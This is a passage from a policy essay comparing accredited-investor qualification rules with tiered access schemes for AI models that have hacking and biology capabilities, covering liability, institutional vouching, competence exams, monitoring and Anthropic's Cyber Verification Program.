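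That paper also discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that tend to go with uninsurable ones. A laboratory whose careless use of a model caused a minor leak would then pay much more than the leak cost, because similar carelessness could have started an epidemic. The paper objects that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find. The extra damages would come too late if the first visible accident were the catastrophe itself.

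*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as a model instead. Developers alone would be liable to the victims of catastrophic accidents, up to a limit and regardless of fault, and would be required to carry insurance. A user's wealth would then no longer matter for the worst accidents, but developers would have a stronger financial reason to choose their users carefully.

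### Skill in the wrong hands

Knowledge helps investors protect themselves. In hacking or virology, knowledge makes a well-meaning user safer and a malicious one more dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects compete. Suppose a well-meaning novice with access has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs others $100,000, and a well-meaning expert has a 0.2% chance, so the expected cost is $2,000 for the novice and $200 for the expert. Suppose also that a malicious novice would use the access to do $1 million of extra harm, and a malicious expert $20 million.

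If 1 in 5,000 applicants is malicious, among novices and experts alike, the average novice causes about $2,200 of expected harm and the average expert about $4,200. Passing a skills test then counts against an applicant, at least when only harm is considered. If a background check has first cut the malicious share to 1 in 50,000, the expected harm is about $2,020 for a novice and $600 for an expert, so the expert is the safer choice. A competence test therefore works much better after another check has screened for malicious intent.

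Experts can do more harm than novices with access, but they can also do more good. The difference in how much harm malicious novices and malicious experts can do also shrinks as models need less help. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over AISI's test network by itself, so an attacker's own skill matters less than it used to.

Orcutt points out that governments usually license drivers and doctors to protect other people from them, so an exam that protects investors from themselves is unusual. An exam for users of hazardous AI would fit the normal pattern better. But it wouldn't detect malicious intent, just as a driving test doesn't identify a competent driver who plans to drive into a crowd. The security-risk checks that American law requires for people who handle dangerous pathogens are a closer precedent for dealing with intent.

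*New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes a bill that would let investors qualify through professional advice instead of income or net worth. An adviser can make up for a client's ignorance but not for malice, so a similar rule for dangerous AI would need a sponsor who supervises the user and loses their own access if the user does harm.

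### What carries over

Some problems with investor tests have little to do with who gets hurt, and AI companies should expect to meet them as well.

Easily checked proxies tend to displace better ones. An income threshold can admit an employee in New York and exclude a colleague who does the same job for less pay in Iowa. A company facing thousands of applications for a hacking model will be tempted to rely on facts that are just as easy to check, such as an employer's name or a passport. In June 2026 the US government used nationality, which is very weak evidence of intent. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with an order blocking foreign nationals from using them. Such an order also shuts out defenders in allied countries. *Sovereign by necessity?*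 (2026) argues that these defenders need the same capabilities that justify the restriction.

Sellers also gain from admitting more people. Private offerings in the US raise about $2.7 trillion a year through the route with less checking of investors and $169 billion through the route that requires verification, according to an SEC commissioner's speech carried by Mondo Visione. AI companies have a similar interest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets them restrict hacking capabilities while still making money from them. Their incentive to admit more people is probably weaker than in finance, though. A start-up can keep the money it raised even if its investors lose theirs, while an AI company whose customer attacks a hospital may face lawsuits or another government order.

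Investor rules and AI access rules can both harm the people they exclude. An excluded investor may miss good returns, and an excluded security firm may fall behind competitors that have the better model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that, on a larger scale, gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Wrongly refusing access to AI also hurts bystanders. If a company refuses access to a hospital's security team, the patients lose protection too. Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals therefore both do more harm when the rules exist to protect others rather than the applicants themselves.

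Self-declaration is even weaker for AI than for investors. A signed statement of purpose may still be worth having, because it gives the company clear grounds to end access if the user uses the AI for something else.

### Why AI thresholds drift in both directions

Inflation has only ever loosened the SEC's thresholds, and the agency estimates that 65.9% of households will qualify by 2052 if nobody changes them. Orcutt regards this as a slow experiment. The original figures were little more than guesses, and each year without a wave of ruined investors suggests that a slightly looser threshold is safe. This is a sensible way to learn about small, visible losses, but it would be a terrible way to learn about biological weapons because the first clear result might be an epidemic.

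AI thresholds also go out of date much faster than investor thresholds, and they can become too strict as well as too loose. As open-weight models catch up, access to the company's model adds less harm, and a threshold that was reasonable at launch begins to exclude people for little benefit. When the company releases a stronger model, the added harm jumps again and the same threshold may be too loose.

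The example below uses the same illustrative checks and applicants as the earlier admission rule, with a benefit of $1,000 per legitimate user. The harm figures are invented.

| Stage | Added harm per misuser | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a restricted model | $40 million | Strict check |
| Free models have partly caught up | $4 million | Moderate check |
| Free models have nearly caught up | $100,000 | Admit everyone |
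| Launch of a stronger restricted model | $80 million | Admit nobody until there is a better check |

A company that kept the strict check throughout would be too strict in the middle two stages and too loose in the last.

The example holds the benefit constant, but legitimate users can also download free models, so the restricted model's extra benefit to them falls too. The case for loosening the access check is strongest when the extra harm falls faster than the extra benefit, for example because criminals switch to free models at once while hospitals lack the staff to run them. If both fall to almost nothing, the check does little to prevent harm and the company might as well drop it.

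Several proposals tie access to capability. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting access to the least risky capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access by default to the riskiest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* warns against giving everyone unrestricted access to each new advance, and against locking down low-risk systems out of fear of the strongest ones. The commentator Leicht describes a staged release, first to defenders and then to customers the developer has reason to trust. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes continually updated tests, so that policy can respond as soon as dangerous capabilities advance.

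Testing only the restricted model would show a company when to tighten its access requirements. To learn when to loosen them, the company also needs to run the same tests on the best free models at least every few months and compare the results.

### Watching users and withdrawing access

AI companies that keep a model on their own servers can monitor its use and withdraw access, two advantages that securities regulators lack. Shevlane saw these abilities as the point of hosting a model this way.

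An accredited investor qualifies once for a given purchase, and nobody then supervises their judgment about it. An AI company can keep collecting evidence about users after admitting them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests looking for unexpected rises in usage or abrupt changes in an account's activity, and penalising users who let unauthorised people into their accounts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes admitting virologists after verification and revoking access from users who try to get around the safeguards. A company can therefore make admission provisional, starting new users on narrow permissions and letting them earn wider ones.

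Good monitoring reduces the need for strict entry checks. If it stops 80% of misusers before they do any damage, the average added harm per misuser falls from, say, $1 million to $200,000. On the earlier illustrative numbers, that is too low to justify even the moderate check.

AI developers can withdraw access quickly. O'Brien reports that Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 and restored Mythos 5 two weeks later to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The shutdown also cut off every legitimate user.

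Neither advantage helps much if the user needs only one answer. Closing an account does not take back an exploit that the user has already copied. One of AISI's test attacks finished in just over five hours, so a weekly review of accounts would have missed it. In biology, the dangerous work may happen months after the last conversation with the model, in a laboratory that the company cannot observe.

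The table sets out how far the reasoning behind each investor criterion survives the move to AI.

| Investor criterion | Rationale | AI counterpart | Does the rationale survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth or income | The investor can absorb a loss and buy advice | Assets or insurance to pay for harm to others | For affordable accidents only; it fails for deliberate misuse and catastrophes |
| Professional licence | It shows knowledge and is easy to verify | A credential in security or biology | Partly; it says little about intent, but the holder has a career to lose |
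| Exam | The investor understands the risks | A test of skill or safe practice | Yes for preventing accidents; skill makes malicious users more dangerous |
| Professional advice | An adviser makes up for the client's ignorance | A sponsor who supervises the user | Only if the sponsor also answers for the user's conduct |
| Existing relationship with the seller | The seller knows the buyer's finances and experience | A record of past use | Largely; past conduct is some evidence of intent, though a patient attacker can build a good record |
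| Self-certification | It is cheap, and the signer bears the loss | A signed statement of purpose | No, except as grounds for withdrawing access |
| Cap on the amount invested | It limits the loss whoever invests | Limits on how much a user can do | Yes for attacks that need heavy use; no where one answer is enough |
| Two of three conditions, as in the EU | One proxy can make up for another's flaws | Several independent checks | Yes, if at least one compulsory check concerns intent |

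## The case for selecting institutions

Most of what an AI company can learn about a stranger comes from other organisations, such as an employer, a past client or a professional register. Supporters of institutional criteria conclude that the company should select organisations rather than individuals. It would admit a bank, a security firm or a university, which would then choose which of its people may use the model and take responsibility for what they do.

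### Why an organisation is easier to trust than a stranger

Organisations leave records that are hard to fake quickly. Company registers give a firm's legal name, address and age, and accreditation bodies publish lists of the firms they have approved. An AI company can check these records without relying on the applicant's word.

An employer can also see things that the AI company cannot. Suppose a security tester asks a model to write an exploit for a payroll server. The AI company can't tell from the request whether the server's owner agreed to the test. The tester's manager has the signed contract, knows which servers it covers, and can question the tester about attacks on any others.

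Organisations also usually have more to lose than individuals. A testing firm that used a model to extort one client would soon lose its other clients, and a court could seize its assets. The firm also has a financial reason to prevent accidents, which a freelancer with little money may lack.

The best argument for selecting institutions, though, is that their access can benefit far more people than a typical individual's. When the organisation that maintains a popular web browser repairs a flaw, it protects everybody who installs the update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving one employee of a payments company access would prevent $10 million of expected harm to its customers, and that the employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. Admitting the company is worthwhile unless misuse would do more than about $100 billion of harm. For an equally trustworthy freelancer whose access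 is worth $1,000 to others, the limit is about $10 million.

However, an organisation consists of many people, any of whom could misuse their access. The payments company's limit falls to about $1.3 billion with 75 users and $100 million with 1,000. The example ignores some extra benefit from extra users, but the case for admitting an institution is clearly stronger when few of its staff have access.

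### Project Glasswing and the importance of what a partner defends

Anthropic based its first large access scheme for hacking capabilities on that argument about benefits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic instead gave it to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

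By then, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a huge number of programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. One repair to a program like FFmpeg protects the users of every product that includes it, once those products update.

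The scheme also had to move quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A company can't vet every defender in that time, so it makes sense to begin with those whose failure would hurt the most people.

That June announcement added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not publish how it reached that figure.

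Choosing partners this way favours organisations with the most people relying on a single piece of software. A water utility serving 50,000 people would fall far below the threshold, although 2,000 such utilities together serve 100 million. Anthropic partly addressed this by including many vendors, because repairing the control software that those utilities buy protects all of them at once. But a vendor can't fix a utility's weak passwords or badly configured network. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access eventually.

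### What the partners found and what got fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

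Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the public record shows few fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's disclosure ledger, as it stood on 2 November, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger contained 5,276 validated, distinct vulnerabilities, of which 217 (about 4%) had been fixed. Of the 4,613 entries that Anthropic had added since September, 1,668 were duplicates.

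These numbers don't show that the partners wasted their access. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the ledger and the partner survey are separate datasets. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched, and a bank that finds and repairs a flaw in its own software has little reason to tell the public. Still, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

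Much of the remaining work has fallen to people outside the selected institutions. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault writes that by early November Stenberg had examined 34 of them, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic says its own bottleneck is the human labour of checking what the models find.

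The claim that large institutions protect many people at once is strongest for those that control the software and have staff to repair it. An organisation that mainly finds flaws in other people's software adds to a queue of unrepaired flaws that is already too long. A selection rule based on importance should therefore give a lot of weight to the ability to repair, which would favour some small groups of maintainers over much larger companies.

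### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing was limited to chosen partners, an approach that cannot scale to hundreds of thousands of them. Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include Mythos models, but they differ in how much hacking work the safeguards allow and in what applicants have to show. The table follows the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

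| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
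| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers that person only | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; devices under the organisation's control; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
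| Evidence | Proof of identity or of the business; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of offensive security work that depends on the type of applicant | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, attacks that knock services offline, and election interference. It also normally requires users to let it keep records of their use to look for misuse. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

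The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 performed at each access tier on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 multi-stage hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users, and 46 of the 50 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Nearly all of the offensive capability therefore becomes available only with Red Team Access, which, unlike Defense Access, is not open to individuals.

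Most of the security controls guard against theft, because even an honest firm becomes a false admission if a criminal gets hold of its account. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model, and anyone who steals one can use it too. A key that expires within a week gives a thief less time to use it. Phishing-resistant login relies on something like a physical security key, which a fake login page can't capture. Anthropic will extend phishing-resistant login to the Defense tier on 15 December 2026.

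Anthropic enforces its seat limits, at least for organisations that use its developer console. Every administrator counts as a user, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. Organisations in the upper two tiers can add only people from the team named in their application. The Defense tier is looser. On the Team plan, for example, every user in the organisation gets access, whether or not they work in security.

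Anthropic relies on applicants to attest to their own controls, which is a weakness. A firm applying for Red Team Access declares that it runs background checks on its staff, but Anthropic's published requirements don't ask for the results. This is self-certification again, even though these checks are the closest the scheme comes to examining the people who will use the model. A firm with a reputation and a contract has more reason to be truthful than an anonymous user ticking a box, but the quality of the checks will vary a great deal between firms.

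### Four routes into Red Team Access

An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses, has to submit the most. It must prove that the employer has a security programme by providing the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current certificate or audit report under the security standards ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II, or evidence of a bug bounty scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least 12 months. It must give its name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one piece of evidence about its work, which can be professional certifications, published research or talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed. Operators of critical infrastructure can use a security obligation that applies to their sector as proof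 of their programme, but they must also show that they are listed in a sector registry.

Some of this evidence is much easier for large companies to produce. American securities rules require listed companies to describe their cybersecurity arrangements in their annual reports, so they have that document whether or not their security is good. A private company with equivalent security may have to pay for an audit.

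A specialist testing firm needs only one proof, which must be in its own name. This can be authority to issue identifiers in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known software flaws, or a recent credit there for finding a flaw. Full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST or Britain's CHECK scheme.

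A recent CVE credit looks like the easiest of these to get, and AI is making it easier. A firm could use a capable model to find a flaw in an open-source program, report it, and offer the credit as evidence of its expertise. The requirement would then loosen without anyone at Anthropic deciding to loosen it, much as inflation loosened the SEC's wealth thresholds.

Smaller firms without any of those proofs have a separate route. The business must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months. A two-person company could meet these requirements without paying for a corporate accreditation.

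Government red teams submit the same details and evidence about their team as in-house teams do, including confirmation that someone approves each test in advance. But they don't have to prove that their employer has a security programme.

Meeting the requirements of a route doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons it may turn an organisation down, including a main business outside cyber defence, customers who are mostly military, intelligence or police, and a legal environment in which somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Institutions bring this last risk because an organisation that Anthropic can easily find and hold to account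 is also easy for its own government to find and pressure.

Former Glasswing members skipped these routes and moved straight into Specialized Access, with no new approval for current models. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for that tier. Two power companies in the same position could therefore end up in different tiers because one joined in June and the other in November. Anthropic had reviewed the earlier members, but it chose them because their software was important, not because they needed to attack a power grid.

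### Letting institutions serve others

Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers. In the managed services Anthropic allows, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives a finished product, such as a report or patch, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products under similar restrictions, but not yet for products that let customers instruct the model freely.

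Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer the model directly, and that a user who can only receive a patch has much less scope for harm. A town's water utility that would never qualify for the higher tiers could therefore benefit from the restricted model by hiring an approved firm. In this way, a small set of trusted institutions extends the model's benefits to many others, though the utility has to pay the firm and accept its choice of what to test.

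### Universities as guarantors in biology

The same approach has supporters in biology, where the obvious institutions are universities and research institutes. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) borrow from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to establish who their customers are, what they intend, and whether their conduct is consistent with that. They argue that biology particularly needs checks on users because checks on content work badly. Software that compares designed proteins with known pathogens will miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it will be harmful.

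The proposal has three tiers, and every user must pass through all of them. In the first, a researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their identity, judges the proposed use and vouches for it. The company or laboratory hosting the model keeps a list of institutions whose endorsements it accepts, with stricter entry requirements for more dangerous models. The host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, or a clean record of compliance. It would also refuse anyone on a government sanctions list or convicted under biological weapons laws.

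The second layer screens what the model produces. A researcher developing influenza vaccines would generate sequences that look like parts of a virus. The system would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit the declared purpose. If a researcher who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the mismatch would lead to a closer review. The third layer tracks behaviour over months and triggers an inquiry when enough small warning signs accumulate. A human has to review the case before anyone loses access.

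Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders. A university could vouch for an independent researcher, supervise the work and risk its standing if something went wrong. If no institution will sponsor someone, the host can treat that as a warning sign. Institutions that repeatedly vouch for problem users could lose access for all their staff, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded.

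The authors think selecting institutions would place little extra burden on researchers, because researchers already need institutional approval for laboratory work and a designed protein has no practical effect until someone makes it in a laboratory. The authors also see little reason for people outside institutions to use tools that could help design a pandemic agent.

OpenAI has also tied biology access to institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The terms in *Trusted access for biology research* allow only "institutionally authorized" research.

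### Whether university oversight can detect bad intent

The proposal depends on the claim that universities already vet their researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. They do, but mostly not for the risk that a researcher would misuse dangerous capabilities. A hiring committee reads publications and calls referees to judge whether a candidate is a good scientist. It may notice a dishonest or alarming candidate, but it doesn't conduct a security investigation. Graduate students are chosen by admissions committees, which look even less at character.

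Biosafety review concentrates on the experiment. Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024*, which describes the work of the university's biosafety panel, covers the containment measures needed to protect workers, the public and the environment from an infectious agent. It also covers "dual use research of concern", meaning research that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or materials that someone could misuse. This category brings deliberate harm into the review, and a panel might well refuse a project that would make a virus more transmissible. But the panel assesses whether the proposed work is dangerous, so a malicious virologist could pass review by describing a respectable project with an excellent containment plan.

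Better accreditation wouldn't obviously change this. A chart by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists what institutions might have to do to earn a biosecurity "seal of approval". The requirements include regular training in bioethics and dual-use research, an assessment to find especially dangerous projects, and an internal body to enforce biosafety rules. These would make careless researchers safer, but a malicious researcher could still complete the training.

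Some recent evidence suggests that scientific standing is not enough. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked them. Such research may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not establish that any of these scientists meant harm. But they suggest that a host should keep monitoring its users after an institution has vouched for them.

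Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens in the United States, as a precedent for relying on institutions. The program better supports relying on them only in part. Laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control daily access, but the federal government, rather than the employer, assesses each individual's security risk through the Department of Justice. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could similarly vet researchers as a second check for the riskiest AI models. They also admit that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that a patient insider would be hard to catch.

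University vouching is still valuable. It confirms that the applicant is a real researcher with a plausible reason to request access, gives investigators a starting point if something goes wrong, and puts a supervisor nearby who may notice odd behaviour. The threat of losing access for everyone at the university gives it a reason to vouch carefully, but could also tempt it to handle a bad case quietly instead of reporting it. A host could reduce that temptation by penalising concealment far more heavily than an honest mistake.

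### Whether accreditation is wealth under another name

Critics can object that institutional criteria repeat the worst feature of the accredited investor rules. Audits, accreditations and bug bounties cost money, so a company that requires them is treating wealth and connections as evidence of trustworthiness. The advantage of the firms it admits may also grow over time. Axios observes that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A firm that gets access early finds more flaws, wins more credits and clients, and has better evidence for its next application.

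The revised programme addresses part of this. Todd notes that the Defense tier is open to smaller security firms and to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. Individuals such as open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can join it on an ordinary paid plan after showing a passport or other government photo ID. A small testing firm applying for the Red Team tier can show a year of trading, two certified testers and a recent client instead of an accreditation.

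A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals can protect more patients than a small one can, whereas an investor's wealth doesn't make their investment more useful to anybody else. To that extent, a company's size is part of the benefit that the AI company is trying to measure, rather than a proxy for character.

The objection is still strong at the boundary between the Defense and Red Team tiers. A self-employed penetration tester can join the lower tier, where the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks, but cannot apply for the higher one, where they blocked none. CyScenarioBench measures offensive work, which the Defense tier isn't meant to allow, so a malware analyst may lose very little by being limited to that tier, while a penetration tester loses nearly everything the programme offers. If the tester incorporates, waits a year and hires a certified colleague, the firm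 can apply, though the tester's skill and honesty will not have changed. The rule does give Anthropic a second person who might notice misuse and a business it can find again, and it delays by a year anyone who sets up a company to misuse the model.

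## The case for testing competence

Supporters of competence criteria would give access to anyone who can show that they will use a hazardous capability well, regardless of employer. A self-employed penetration tester, who may have no institution to apply through, could still sit an exam. The SEC may soon take a similar approach to investors.

### Why a test might beat a reference

A test holds everyone to one standard. In a penetration testing exam, a large bank's employee and a self-taught candidate attack the same machines and need the same mark, and neither needs a manager or professor to vouch for them. OffSec, a training company, says it awards the OSCP, one of the best-known certificates in the field, to anyone who passes its exam, with no prerequisites.

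A test can also pick out people who will turn access into useful work. A user who can't tell a real flaw from a false one adds to the mistaken reports that maintainers such as cURL's already have to sort through, while a skilled user might send them a confirmed flaw and a working fix. Under the earlier admission rule, someone who will do ten times as much good as another applicant is worth admitting at nearly ten times the chance of misuse, if the potential harm is the same. The potential harm is usually somewhat greater, though, because a skilled user could do more damage if malicious.

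### Skill, safe handling and the rules

An exam could measure technical skill, safe handling or knowledge of the rules, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a shop hires a tester to attack its website, and the tester's AI agent finds a password that also opens a database at the shop's payment company. Getting into the database takes technical skill. Knowledge of the rules means understanding that the contract covers only the shop, and that breaking into the payment company's computers without permission is a crime. Safe handling means stopping the agent before it tries the password, telling the client, and making sure the payment company hears about the problem privately so that the company can fix it before anyone publishes it.

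Safe handling is most directly relevant to accidental harm, and it matters more as agents do more of the work. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks them, so the user has to set limits in advance. Users still need some technical skill, because someone who can't follow what the agent is doing won't notice when it leaves the authorised target.

None of the three reveals a plan to do harm, but a user who has passed a test on the rules can't easily plead ignorance when the company closes the account.

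Some evidence suggests that exam content affects later behaviour, though it comes from finance. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied a 2010 change to the American exam for investment advisers that shifted its content from rules and ethics towards technical material. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) reports that the data covered nearly 1.2 million people. In the same article, Kowaleski says such studies are rare because researchers can seldom observe both the training and the later behaviour.

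Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, and did more than teach specific rules or alter who entered the profession. If so, much of the benefit came from preparing for the exam, and an AI company might get that benefit even from an exam that most people pass. The finding is also evidence against a purely technical test, since the version with more technical material was associated with worse conduct. But advisers have clients and careers to lose, and most of their misconduct is probably opportunistic, so the study gives little reason to think that an ethics section would stop someone who applied for access in order to attack a hospital.

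No study seems to have tested whether security testers with certificates do better or more honest work than those without, even though Anthropic already accepts these certificates as evidence for Red Team Access.

### What the security certificates examine

Three of those certificates are the OSCP, the GPEN and CREST's certificate for registered penetration testers. Candidates for OffSec's OSCP have almost 24 hours to break into six machines on a private network, then another day to write a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. The GPEN exam, run by the certification body GIAC, is shorter and broader, and combines questions with hands-on tasks in virtual machines. CREST, an industry body that also accredits testing firms, asks candidates to find and exploit known flaws in systems like those of a medium-sized or large organisation. Britain's National Cyber Security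 Centre treats CREST's certificate as the minimum for team members in its CHECK scheme, according to CREST's *CRT FAQs*.

OffSec's *OSCP+ Standalone Exam* costs $1,699 for two attempts within 90 days. Prices for the other exams are less certain. LabList's *GIAC Penetration Tester* lists the GPEN exam alone at $999 and the accompanying course at about $8,500 to $9,000. Cyphere, a security firm, lists the CREST exam at £600 for non-members, plus £275 for a more basic certificate that candidates must hold first.

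| | OSCP+ | GPEN | CREST Registered Penetration Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 23 hours 45 minutes, then 24 hours for the report | 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Pass mark | 70 out of 100 | 73% | 60% in each of two parts |
| Where candidates sit it | Remotely, with a supervisor watching | Remotely or at a test centre | Test centre only, with no internet |
| Exam price | $1,699 | About $999 | £600, plus £275 for the earlier certificate |
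| Valid for | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Coverage of safe handling | A thorough report | Planning and scoping a test | A signed code of conduct |

The OSCP, GPEN and CREST exams mainly test skill. An OSCP candidate attacks a set of assigned machines, so the exam barely tests whether they would stay within a real client's limits. The GPEN comes closer, because its syllabus includes planning and scoping. CREST makes candidates sign a code of conduct when they book. Those who break it can lose their certificate and be barred from future exams, and CREST may notify third parties or take legal action, according to Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. These penalties give working testers a reason to follow the code, though signing it doesn't show that they are honest.

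Renewing a certification doesn't always require proving competence again. GPEN holders can submit 36 continuing-education credits instead of taking the current exam, according to DoD COOL's *Global Information Assurance Certification (GIAC)*. OffSec offers a similar choice for the OSCP+, and people who let it lapse keep the ordinary OSCP for life, according to OffSec's *PEN-200*. An AI company that accepts any OSCP may therefore be relying on an exam passed in 2012, long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent.

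### Credited flaws and published work

A record of past work requires no exam fee and may be better evidence of conduct than a test. A credit in the CVE catalogue shows that somebody found a software flaw and that it became public, usually after a report to the people who could fix it. The finder could perhaps have sold it to criminals instead. But AI is making credits easier to earn, the catalogue includes trivial flaws as well as serious ones, and a credit for one flaw doesn't show what the finder did with any others.

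A bug bounty history can show more than a three-hour exam. Bug bounty schemes set rules for which systems outsiders may attack and how they report what they find. Someone with 60 accepted reports over five years and no complaints has followed such rules many times, with real systems and real money at stake. Even a patient attacker would need years of useful work to build such a record.

Published research and conference talks show that a person understands a subject well enough to explain it and answer questions. Language models can now write papers, so a live talk with hostile questions is the better test of that understanding. Papers and talks are weaker evidence that the person handles dangerous information safely. A researcher who publishes a working exploit before a patch is ready may look brilliant while putting thousands of people at risk.

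Requiring evidence of past work favours people who work in public under their own names. Anthropic asks that the name on the evidence match the applicant's and that bug bounty profiles be public. A talented newcomer, or a malware analyst whose employer forbids publication, may have nothing to submit. An exam can give both a way to show their competence.

### Cheating with AI

Exams are becoming harder to trust just as companies might want to rely on them. In November 2026 the top scorer in South Korea's national tax accountant exam admitted to using a miniature camera, a smartphone and AI to get answers. The candidate cheated in both stages, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026), and the government began investigating 528 categories of national qualification. One confession doesn't show how common such cheating is,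 but someone who only needed to pass could presumably use the same method.

Remote exams are the most vulnerable to cheating. ACCA, a British accounting body with almost 260,000 members, decided that AI had made online exams too hard to police, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. Since March 2026 it has held exams in centres, except in countries that have none, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. If an AI company copied this exception, people could travel to a country without a centre to take the exam remotely and cheat.

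Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, argues that layers of security can keep remote exams trustworthy while giving candidates more choice. Dalrymple works for the testing company PSI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but the point about access is fair, because a test centre 500 miles away also excludes people.

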